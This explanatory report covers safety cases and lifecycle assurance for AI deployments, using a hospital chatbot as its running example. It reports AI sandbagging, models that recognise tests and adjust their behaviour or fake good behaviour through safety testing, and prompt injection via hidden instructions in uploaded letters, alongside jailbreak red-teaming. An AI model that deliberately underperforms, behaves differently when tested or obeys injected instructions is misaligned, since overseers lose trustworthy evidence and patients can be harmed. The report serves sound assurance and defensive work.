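# Safety cases and lifecycle assurance for AI deployments, and how security controls are checked

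## What assurance of an AI deployment is and who takes part in it

Assurance is the work of giving someone justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety or security. In AI, the system is usually a product that an organisation has put to a particular use, and the person who wants that confidence may be a manager, a customer, a regulator or a member of the public. *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, includes a scenario in which a hospital puts a chatbot on its website so that patients can ask general health questions and book appointments. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a kind of AI that produces text in reply to text, and the hospital rents access to the model from an outside company. What would justify the hospital in saying that the chatbot is safe and secure?

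A successful demonstration or a good score on a medical exam would be some evidence, but not enough. Neither would show what the chatbot does when a frightened patient gives a muddled description of chest pain, or when someone types instructions meant to make it cancel other people's appointments.

### Safety, security and the parts of an argument

Safety engineers start from harm, which ETSI's guide defines as injury or damage to health, damage to property or the environment, or interference with a person's fundamental rights. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which here is a chatbot that can give wrong advice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows established safety practice in defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Wrong answers about visiting hours may well be more common than those about drug doses, but they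 do far less harm.

The usual first step is to remove a hazard where possible, for instance by barring the chatbot from discussing doses. If the hospital cannot do that, it tries to make the harm rarer or less severe, and someone then has to accept the remaining risk. A "safe" deployment therefore still carries some risk, which British regulators ask to be "as low as reasonably practicable". *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an offshore safety official, explains that under this standard, the greater the risk, the more money the operator can reasonably be expected to spend on controlling it.

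To justify accepting the remaining risk, the hospital needs a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what it asserts, for example that the chatbot directs anyone who describes the signs of a heart attack to the emergency services. The evidence might be 500 scripted conversations, in 498 of which the chatbot did the right thing. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. To make it, the hospital has to establish whether the scripts included patients who write poor English or mention the pain only in passing, whether the version it tested is the one patients now use, and whether two failures in 500 are acceptable and who decided that. Until it has done so, the 498 successes give the claim little support. A safety case is a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

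Security deals with deliberate attacks, whereas safety deals with harm from any cause. One attack specific to language models is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that leads the model to produce unintended or harmful output. The text can be in a chat message or in a PDF that the chatbot reads. A security control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces the risk of attack, such as a limit on what the chatbot can do in the booking system.

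Safety and security overlap, since an attacker who gets the chatbot to give dangerous advice has caused a safety failure through a security failure. But neither guarantees the other. The hospital's chatbot could be impossible for outsiders to tamper with and still give the wrong dose to everyone who asks, or it could give excellent advice and leave the appointment records open to anybody. The same evidence can also matter differently for safety and security. Two failures in 500 may be tolerable if they occur at random, but an attacker can search for the wordings that fail and send them repeatedly. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, despite efforts to integrate them.

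It also matters whether a claim is about the model or the system built around it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data. An AI system is the engineered whole, which at the hospital includes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a patient types anything), the documents the chatbot looks up, the link to the booking software and the staff who take over when the chatbot cannot handle a request. Neither the hospital nor the company that trained the model can assemble the full evidence alone, because the company can test the model but has never seen the booking software, and the hospital can test the whole system but cannot look inside the model.

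In ETSI's standard, a developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator deploys and maintains it, and a data custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data that the model or system uses. One organisation can hold several roles. The model company is a developer, and so is the hospital, because it builds a chatbot on top of the model. The hospital is also the system operator and, for its own patient records, the data custodian.

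### The chatbot from design to retirement

The standard divides the life of an AI system into five stages: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The hospital makes choices at each stage, and whether a later checker can understand them depends on what the hospital wrote down at the time.

At the design stage, the hospital decides what the chatbot may do in the booking system. Full access is the quickest to set up, but a prompt injection, or even a confused conversation, could then cancel other patients' appointments. The standard requires that the chatbot have only the permissions its function needs. ETSI's guide suggests listing the proposed connections with their permissions and asking a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them. That list, with a reason for each permission, is the record a checker can compare with the settings in the live system.

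Whoever writes the system prompt during development decides, among other things, how the chatbot responds when a patient sounds seriously ill. The likely failure is an ordinary editing mistake, such as a developer deleting the line about emergencies while shortening the prompt to make the replies friendlier. Nobody notices because the chatbot still sounds fine. The guide recommends logging every change to the prompt, with the date, a description and the user ID of the person who made it, and alerting administrators when someone alters the parts that act as safeguards.

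At deployment, the hospital decides whether to open the chatbot to patients, and for which questions. Patients may then use it for something the hospital never tested. For example, a parent might ask about a baby's fever when all the test questions concerned adults. The guide describes testing chatbots before release for accuracy, performance under load and resistance to common attacks. It also has the operator warn users that the chatbot can struggle with complex or ambiguous queries, and encourage them to turn to a human when the stakes are high. The record to keep is the test report, which is much more useful if it identifies the exact model version, prompt and settings. Without those details, a checker cannot tell whether the hospital released the same system it tested.

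In the maintenance stage, the model company releases new versions, and the hospital has to decide whether and when to adopt them. Safeguards that worked with the old model may fail with the new one, even if the hospital has not changed its prompt. The standard recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again. A checker can then compare the new results with the old ones.

Session logs also give checkers some evidence. The guide advises operators to record timestamps, session numbers and response times, and to avoid keeping full conversations unless they anonymise them or need them for troubleshooting. This is sensible privacy practice for a hospital, but a checker who wants to know what the chatbot told a particular patient may find only a record that a conversation took place.

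When the hospital retires the chatbot, it decides what to delete. Conversations containing health details could otherwise remain on a supplier's server long after the project ends. The guide calls for secure deletion of conversation logs, prompts and configurations, and for the data custodian to verify the result. The custodian's signed confirmation is the record. Deletion also destroys evidence, so the hospital should first settle how long it must keep records for complaints and investigations.

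### Who checks, and what kind of check it is

The hospital itself does most of the checking. It knows the chatbot's daily use better than anyone else, but it also has the strongest reason to find the chatbot acceptable. As a customer, the hospital can also check the model company. ETSI's guide tells it to ask for evidence that the company follows the standard and for assurances about model safety and data handling. It is unclear how much of this a single hospital can get from a large AI company.

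An independent third party should have no stake in the outcome, though the organisation whose work it checks often pays its fee. For chatbots, the guide proposes accredited penetration testers, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them, so the hospital could meet every requirement without any outside testing of the chatbot.

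These parties also do different kinds of work, and the terms for it are easy to confuse. Testing means running the chatbot and observing the result. Reviewing an argument means reading the hospital's case and asking whether the evidence supports the claims, which a reviewer can do without using the chatbot. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors written guidance for this work, including what to expect of claims, arguments and evidence. An audit compares practice with stated criteria. If the hospital requires a second person to approve every change to the prompt, the auditor might check thirty log entries for a second name. Certification adds a formal statement from a trusted body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Regulatory approval is a decision by a public authority with the legal power to refuse.

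Experience with industrial plants suggests that one kind of check is a poor substitute for another. Wilkinson writes that it was not unusual for regulators to find a mismatch between an installation and its safety case. Some well-managed sites submitted poor cases, and some poor sites submitted cases that made conditions look better than they were. Someone who read only the safety cases could have ranked these sites in the wrong order. Regulators therefore both assessed the safety case and verified practice on site, sometimes before accepting the case and sometimes after.

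Once the regulator accepted a case, the operator's account of how it would run the plant became legally binding, and running it any other way was an offence. A certificate for the chatbot would have no such effect unless a law or contract gave it one. If the certificate covered only a security standard, it would also not show whether the medical advice was good.

### Where safety cases came from

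The practice of making operators argue for the safety of their own plants developed in Britain. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, as Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. Under the Act of that year a nuclear plant needs a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions is an adequate safety case. Factory rules of the period could be highly prescriptive. Regulations of 1965 on power presses, which Wilkinson quotes, forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. In 1972 an inquiry under Lord Robens favoured a different principle, that those who create a risk must control it and that regulations should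 set goals and leave the solutions to them. Safety cases came later to offshore oil, after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded on 6 July 1988 and 167 people died. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, which Thompson and Taylor (2018) quote in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, was that regulations should oblige operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Such regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE also applied safety cases to the railways, and the armed forces used them too. Haddon-Cave (2017), a judge, discusses one that the Ministry of Defence outsourced in 2004–5 for its Nimrod aircraft. The United States kept a prescriptive approach offshore. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* describes how the Deepwater Horizon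 disaster of 2010 was followed by calls for something closer to the British system.

AI developers took up the idea much later. Feakins and colleagues trace the interest to 2024, when the British government's AI Security Institute adopted safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) as a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues describe the companies' commitments as voluntary, whereas nuclear and offshore operators wrote their cases for a regulator that could stop them from operating. Those operators could also draw on settled industry standards, which frontier AI still lacks, according to Feakins and colleagues.

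People who agree that the hospital owes its patients a justification can still disagree about its form. Many researchers on frontier AI hold that each system needs its own safety case, argued for its particular use and setting. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety profession, respond that assurance must run from design to retirement, because a case written just before release comes too late to change how the developer built the system. Standards bodies such as ETSI seem to favour starting with common security requirements that every deployment must meet, whatever else its operator argues. Critics such as Ryan Greenblatt, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expect safety cases to reassure people more than inform them, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering and reporting evidence about risk.

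## The view that each system needs its own argued safety case

People who want a safety case for every system point to how quickly AI changes. A regulator's list of required tests may be out of date a year later, and the regulator will usually know less about a new system than its developers do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes letting developers choose their own methods and asking them to explain why the system is safe enough. The burden of proof lies with the developer, because reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

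In describing its work on safety cases in 2024, AISI, the AI Security Institute, also said that developers take different approaches to safety, so each should be able to build a case around its own technical choices and planned deployment setting. A case for a model in a coding tool would not carry over to the same model on a hospital website.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues think safety cases are better than rules only in some settings. Rules are public, short and cheap to follow, and inspectors can apply them consistently. Reviewing a safety case takes judgement, so a weak case sometimes passes, and a regulator has more room to do a company favours. They think safety cases are worth these drawbacks for frontier AI because few companies build it, those companies can afford the work, and nobody yet knows which precise rules would reduce the risk enough. Most of these conditions don't hold for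 hospital chatbots, since there are thousands of hospitals, few have safety engineers, and a simple rule such as "no access to other patients' bookings" would do a lot of good. The paper is about catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues accept that regulators could turn good practices from safety cases into rules as the technology matures.

It is less clear how literally to take the burden of proof. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write for AISI in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet produce "full and correct safety cases" for frontier systems. Buhl, Sett and colleagues accept that developers should hold back sufficiently advanced systems until an adequate case is possible. They also want developers to start writing cases now, for practice, but they want decision-makers to avoid relying on them until the methods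 improve. A company could easily start writing cases and forget that they aren't yet reliable enough to base decisions on.

### How a developer builds a case

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts older methods of safety analysis into six steps for building a safety case. Other writers divide the work differently but follow much the same order.

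The developer first states which system the case covers, who can use it, how long the case applies, and which changes would require a new one. In an example by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software. The case lapses once the model has improved by more than that.

The developer also has to set an acceptable level of risk. In the same illustration, it is less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues mention 0.1% over the deployment period as a possible limit for a catastrophe, and want lower limits for worse outcomes. These numbers are examples, but they are so far apart that the choice of limit could easily affect whether a system passes.

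The developer next identifies the ways the system could cause harm. "The system won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the developer replaces it with claims about specific outcomes, such as that nobody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This step also reveals assumptions about the setting, such as whether customers will obey the terms of service.

The developer then breaks the top claim into subclaims, and those into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues also divide the system, having the developer examine each part alone and then how the parts interact. At the hospital, a chatbot that reads patients' uploaded letters and booking software that accepts commands from a chatbot may each be harmless alone. If the two are connected, a letter with hidden instructions can cancel an appointment.

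Evidence can be a test result, a mathematical proof, a forecast, an expert's judgement or a written procedure. Reviewers need to check whether it is relevant to the claim, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues recommend that they repeat some of the tests themselves.

After that the developer looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Because few people search hard for faults in their own work, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the evaluator hears both sides, as in a trial. They credit the term to Haddon-Cave, who proposed it after investigating the loss of a Nimrod aircraft. AISI cautions that a failed attempt to break a system is good evidence only if the attackers were capable and had a strong incentive to succeed.

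In the process that Buhl, Hilton and colleagues sketch, a writer sends the safety case to a red team (people who look for weaknesses by acting as opponents). The red team either returns it with criticisms or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. The case stays open to revision after release. If it assumes that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual share and revise the case when the two differ.

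### A small case for the hospital chatbot

Most authors draw a safety case as a diagram, and two notations are common. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. A goal in GSN is roughly a claim in CAE, a strategy is the way the author breaks the goal down, and a solution is the evidence at the bottom of the diagram. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE because newcomers find it easier to read.

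Suppose the hospital's top claim is that the chatbot is safe enough to answer adults' general health questions and manage their own bookings, as long as the model and the prompt stay the same. A short case in the CAE style might have these four subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What must hold for the evidence to count | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sends at least 999 in 1,000 adults who describe signs of a heart attack to the emergency services | Scripted conversations about chest pain, with scores from two doctors | The scripts resemble what patients type | The doctors disagreed about a fifth of the replies |
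| It never states a drug dose | A filter that blocks doses, and a log of attempts to get round it | The filter recognises doses in words as well as figures | A tester got the reply "half a tablet twice a day" |
| It cannot change another patient's booking | The permission settings in the booking software | The live settings match the ones on file | An engineer widened the permissions last month to fix a fault |
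| Staff can switch it off within an hour of a serious error | The record of a practice shutdown | News of a real error would reach staff as quickly | Nobody reads the error reports at weekends |

The step from the top claim to the four subclaims is a decomposition, which works only if the subclaims cover every serious way the chatbot could do harm. In CAE, the author writes that assumption down as a side-claim. Here the side-claim is false because nothing in the table deals with a parent who asks about a baby's fever, and the public website will attract parents. Supporters of safety cases would call this a success for the method, since the gap is easier to see in four lines than in a folder of test reports.

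In the chest-pain row, the author also replaces a claim about real patients with one about scripted patients, because the hospital can test only the second. Much of the evidence about AI systems depends on a similar substitution.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of defeater in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The tester's "half a tablet" is a rebutting defeater, because it shows the claim to be false. The doctors' disagreement undermines the evidence. The unread weekend reports undercut the inference, because the practice shutdown did go well but is weak evidence of how a shutdown would go on a Sunday.

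In GSN, the hospital would draw the top claim as a goal and attach "adults, public website, current model" as context, without changing the content. AISI was unsure how much structure suits AI safety cases and expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments.

### Four reasons why a system might be safe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a reliable security firm says it is secure (deference).

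An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without any restrictions. A control argument is that restrictions such as monitoring and isolation would prevent the harm even if the system or its users tried to cause it.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but claims that it will reliably behave well. The evidence is good behaviour across many tests. That behaviour may not carry over if real use differs from the tests, if a very rare input triggers bad behaviour, or if the system behaves well only until it has a better opportunity to misbehave. A deference argument relies on another AI system's judgement that this one is safe, so the developer must first show that the other system is competent and honest.

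Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as AI became more capable. They rated sixteen specific arguments for practicality, strength and how well each would hold up for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. Tests for dangerous capabilities, which support inability arguments, scored high on practicality and strength but low on the last measure, because a system able to automate half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the abilities the tests look for.

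Inability was nevertheless the natural place to start. In the standard argument, a red team lists the ways to cause the harm and designs safe "proxy tasks" that anyone would have to master to cause it. If the model fails the tasks even after training aimed at them, the developer infers that it could not cause the harm either. The developer also has to show that the model will not pick up the ability after release, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. The last point is hard to show, because people keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools. A margin of safety helps, because a model that fails even much easier versions of the tasks is unlikely to become dangerous with a better prompt.

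### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute, applied this argument to hacking in a template for developers to fill in. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They stated the threshold in words because they did not think anyone could reliably evaluate a numerical one.

The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, revising the case, and taking the system offline in an emergency. It records two defeaters for this approach, which are that harm could come faster than the monitoring and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to switch off its product.

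For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone without technical skills uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the risk models with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a system too weak for those will also be too weak for harder ones.

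The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can score them instantly by checking for the string. The claim is that the AI cannot raise the unskilled attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Setting the pass mark takes more work than scoring, because the developer needs to know how both would score with only an internet search to help them. Experiments with volunteers can provide these baselines, though volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation.

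Finally, the template covers whether the test brought out everything the model can do. Evaluators may not have tried hard enough, for instance if they tested the model without tools that any hacker would give it. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The main safeguard against both is fine-tuning, here meaning further training on examples of successful solutions. It can fail if the examples are poor, and a hostile state may have better ones than the developer. Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to see the records of individual test runs.

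The template shows that many conditions must hold before a low score on a hacking test can help justify releasing a model. It also lists weaknesses in its argument, including the developer's temptation to pick tasks that the model does badly on. But it covers only one kind of risk, and Goemans and colleagues did not think a complete safety case for a frontier model was feasible in 2024.

### When the system can do the harm

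Inability arguments have weakened more than other safety arguments as models have become more capable. In February 2025 Barrett and colleagues wrote that current systems were at the second of Anthropic's five safety levels and that an inability argument might be adequate for them. By May Anthropic had activated its third-level safeguards for a new model, and OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of its own high-risk threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a plan for misuse in which the developer argues from inability until the model has the dangerous ability, and from safeguards after that.

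The evidence for trustworthiness is also dated. Goemans and colleagues thought the frontier models of 2024 "very unlikely" to be capable of deliberate sandbagging. That judgement covered only those models, so a developer now would need fresh evidence. If a model can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, good results are also weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

A narrower claim is more likely to remain true when the model improves. If the booking software is secure and refuses requests to change other patients' bookings, even a more capable chatbot cannot change them. Strictly, this is a control argument, because it depends on a restriction.

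*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what a developer can argue when it can no longer claim that its AI is incapable of causing serious harm. In the example, an imaginary company has an AI assistant that could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and under $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The company trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, checks users' identities, screens requests and replies with separate AI classifiers, and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards) and patches the weaknesses it finds.

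A red team then tries to get harmful requests answered, and the company records how long each member takes. Banning red-teamers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the company adds a time penalty instead. A separate team measures how long a banned user needs to get back in.

The company still has to turn hours of effort into a level of risk. Its "uplift model" estimates the expected damage per year as

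R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that a novice who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The company works out R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

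The model represents safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted assistant would make 5 requests a day and need 100 answers, which takes 20 days. If the red team's results suggest that getting those 100 answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 60 days. Many people would have given up by then, which lowers the expected damage.

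The red team keeps working after release, because many more people are then looking for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is heading for the limit, the company promises to fix the problem or restrict access within a month. In one simulation, every safeguard failed at once and the risk took three months to cross the limit, so responding within a month was fast enough. However, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the simulation used example values. Their method does not yet cover harms that someone could cause in a few days.

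The written case has three main branches. The first is the claim that helping novices along the one pathway is the only way the assistant can add risk above the limit. The second is that the safeguards and the company's promises keep that risk below the limit, and the third is that the safeguards will stay in place. Most of the detail is in the second branch, which includes claims that the test requests resemble real ones, that red-teamers are more skilled than novices, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. One reason given for the last of these claims is that language models did not then seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing.

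This is a better argument than "our testers found it hard to break", because it connects the testers' results to a decision. But the example relies on expert assessment alone for several important claims, including the claim that the uplift model errs on the side of caution. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call the model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think that is generally more useful than no model. Very cautious estimates would not fully solve the problem, because they could raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

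### How much confidence a case can give

Suppose the hospital runs 10,000 test conversations that fairly represent what patients type, and the chatbot makes no serious mistake. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 conversations is (1 − p)^10,000. At the usual 95% confidence level, the hospital can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

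As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on a chatbot's failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests it has passed without a failure. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, and at that rate the chatbot would fail 300 times in a million conversations. The real rate may be far lower, but the tests alone cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests.

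The chest-pain subclaim allows one failure in 1,000, so by the same arithmetic the hospital would need about 3,000 failure-free scripts to support it. With 2 failures in 500, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.25%, more than twelve times the permitted rate.

Doubts also add up across a case. If the top claim depends on ten independent subclaims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a 95% chance overall, the hospital would need about 99.5% for each subclaim. Subclaims are rarely independent, so the actual figure could range from 50%, if no two could be false at once, to 95%, if they were always all true or all false together. If a subclaim is false, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, though harm will not necessarily follow.

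Barrett and colleagues estimated the probability that a claim in a fragment of the cyber template was true. The claim was that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the AI offline: one day to notice, five to revise the case and one to shut down. They gave each of the fragment's seven components a made-up but plausible probability between 60% and 90%, and multiplying these gave about 17%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component and subtracts the total from one, gave zero. For the fragment to reach 95%, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%, and a full case has many more components.

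Multiplying is correct only if the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the cautious method too, but its result is a valid lower bound even without independence. They also point out that both methods have the drawback of giving lower confidence to a more thorough case, with more claims written down, than to a careless one.

Their proposals are mostly about handling doubt well. To estimate probabilities, they suggest a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Language models replace the experts, which makes the exercise easy to repeat and leaves a record of the reasoning. The estimates may still be wrong, and models with similar training could make the same mistakes.

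They also propose that the team that wrote the case look for defeaters first, followed by colleagues outside the team and then third parties. They rank doubts by adding the probability that a doubt is justified to the confidence the case would gain if it were not, then dividing the sum by the effort of finding out. In their example, a doubt about slow detection of attacks scores 1.38 and a doubt about managers ignoring the shutdown procedure under pressure scores 0.85, so the team would investigate detection first. The team would address doubts about the logic of the case before scoring the others.

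Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a one-page picture that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. They prefer negative wording because "a 10% chance of harm" is harder to approve without scrutiny than "a 90% chance of no harm".

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who devised the method that the paper applies, advise against reading much into its absolute figures. They use the figures to compare versions of an argument or to find where more work would help. That seems a sensible use here too. A developer can take a score of 17% as a sign that the case is far from finished, but not as an 83% chance that the system will cause harm.

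### How a security case differs

A security case has the same parts as a safety case, but someone is trying to make its top claim false. This changes how much the tests show, because the figure of 300 failures in a million was based on the assumption that patients type more or less at random, whereas an attacker repeats whatever works. A security case therefore needs evidence about how much effort an attack takes, which is why Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues measured time as well as counting failures.

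Security evidence also goes out of date sooner. A test of how the chatbot handles chest pain stays useful while the model, the prompt and the patients stay roughly the same, but a test of its resistance to prompt injection can lose its value as soon as somebody posts a new technique. In the safeguards example, the red team therefore watches social media and can buy jailbreaks on the black market. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues imagine a company's incident team opening the safety case after a jailbreak appears online, to check whether the existing safeguards cover it.

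Publication is a harder problem because outsiders can find faults in a safety case only if they can read it, but attackers could learn from a detailed security case which defences exist and which attacks nobody has tested. The hospital could publish its top claim and the reviewers' names, and show the details only to the reviewers, but the public would then have to trust them. Goemans and colleagues note that secrecy can also hurt the developer writing the case, who may unknowingly leave out attack methods that governments keep secret.

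Security engineers were using such cases well before AI companies took an interest. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), a review of the research, warns that safety methods need care when applied to security, because the two fields differ in nature and maturity. It also found that methods for building the arguments did not address whether an argument covers all the relevant security claims, and that methods for producing evidence did not address how to tell when there is enough. These omissions are serious because an attacker needs only one route that the case left out.

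### Structures that developers can reuse

Writing every safety case from scratch is slow, and a small organisation may not manage it. AISI has encouraged two kinds of starting point, sketches and templates. A sketch is a best guess at the argument for one system, detailed enough for critics to challenge. A template is a rough argument that others can adapt, such as the one for cyberattacks.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, go further and offer a library of parts. They classify claims, arguments and evidence, provide templates for combining them, and add four patterns for problems that come up often with AI:

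- discovering what a system can do only by testing it
- judging a system when no agreed right answer exists
- keeping a case valid while the model changes
- deciding whether a risk falls below a set threshold

Lee and colleagues apply the approach to a system that evaluates tenders for a government. Where there is no agreed right answer, a developer can argue that the AI is no riskier than the process it replaces. A hospital might compare its chatbot with the telephone line that patients used before. It would first have to find out how good the telephone line was, and Lee and colleagues point out that many existing systems used for such comparisons were never formally certified.

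The pattern for changing models matters even more to the hospital. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may update a model without telling the organisation that built a product on it, which leaves the organisation with a safety case for a system that no longer exists. They propose software that updates a case as new test results arrive, a second tool that regulators or accredited reviewers can use to check the case, and a registry of approved versions.

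*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) takes up the same problem for AI agents, which can write code, change their tools and help produce the evidence about themselves. It recommends that a safety case record what authority people have given the agent, which assumptions have changed and which events would invalidate the argument. For the chatbot, such a list might include a new model version, an edit to the emergency instructions in the prompt and a change to the booking permissions.

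Shared templates carry a risk, because a hospital can fill in every box without asking whether the template fits. Feakins and colleagues, who think AI researchers have made too little use of the older safety profession's methods, reworked some existing safety case sketches into their own case study. A good template could still help a hospital that has no safety engineer, particularly if it has a box for other possible users and someone thinks to include parents.

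## The view that assurance must run from design to retirement

Safety engineers at the University of York base their criticism of AI safety cases on the difference between considering a hazard during design and considering it just before release. If the hospital fills in a safety case template in the week before release, it may well remember that parents will use the chatbot. But by then it has chosen the model, connected the booking software and trained its staff, and the cheapest remedy left is a notice saying that the chatbot is for adults. If someone had raised the matter during design, the hospital could have built the chatbot to pass every question about a child to a nurse.

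### What the York engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues reviewed safety cases and frameworks produced by AI companies, AISI and researchers close to them, and concluded that most justify releasing a system after its development is over. For example, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues focus on deployment decisions, though they say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. The York engineers argue that, under a safety case of this kind, a system counts as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it.

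They compare this with aerospace. Engineers test aircraft parts before release, for example against bird strikes, but testing is only one of many steps. An aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made decisions throughout the design that lowered the chance of harm. No aviation regulator would accept that a plane was safe just because it had not crashed so far.

Both Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues and Buhl, Sett and colleagues recommend safety cases partly because nuclear power and other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues also object that if AI developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' record is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. They think what remains, the presentation of evidence at release, would then need a different name.

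Feakins and colleagues also raise narrower objections. One is that the cyber template links its claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks directly to evidence, without an argument in between. Researchers at AISI have suggested that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues expect them to matter more as systems become more capable. They also object to the "risk case" that outside experts would write against the developer. Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, and its inventor meant it to replace the safety case. Neither fact shows that a second team arguing the opposite side would be useless for AI.

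The general complaint applies more to some of this work than to the rest. The 2025 misuse example already provides for testing after release, but it covers much less of what the company could have done earlier. Feakins and colleagues mention two such choices: filtering information about weapons out of the training data, and considering, before anyone builds it, the risks of a new model design that would hide the model's reasoning.

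### The reply from testing

An aircraft designer starts with a specification and can predict a good deal from physics. A language model can learn to find flaws in software from training on an enormous amount of text and code, even though nobody specified that ability, and the developer discovers it by testing. This is why Lee and colleagues included a separate pattern in their library for discovering a system's abilities through testing. On this view, a safety case for a large model has to rest mostly on tests of the finished model, because little else is informative.

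The York engineers concede part of this. They expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, and they have little hope for formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets its specification.

However, the reply does not settle when the testing should happen. A developer who finds a dangerous ability halfway through training can still change the data or the training method, but one who finds it in the last week can do little except restrict access or delay the release. Many decisions, such as which systems the model can reach during a test and who has the authority to stop it, do not depend on predicting the model. The reply seems to be a strong argument against trying to design a large model to be safe from first principles, but a weak reason to begin the safety case late.

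### From hazard to requirement to evidence

The method York recommends starts with the system and its setting. As the team identifies hazards and assesses and reduces their risks, it records each step in a hazard log, along with who is responsible for each action.

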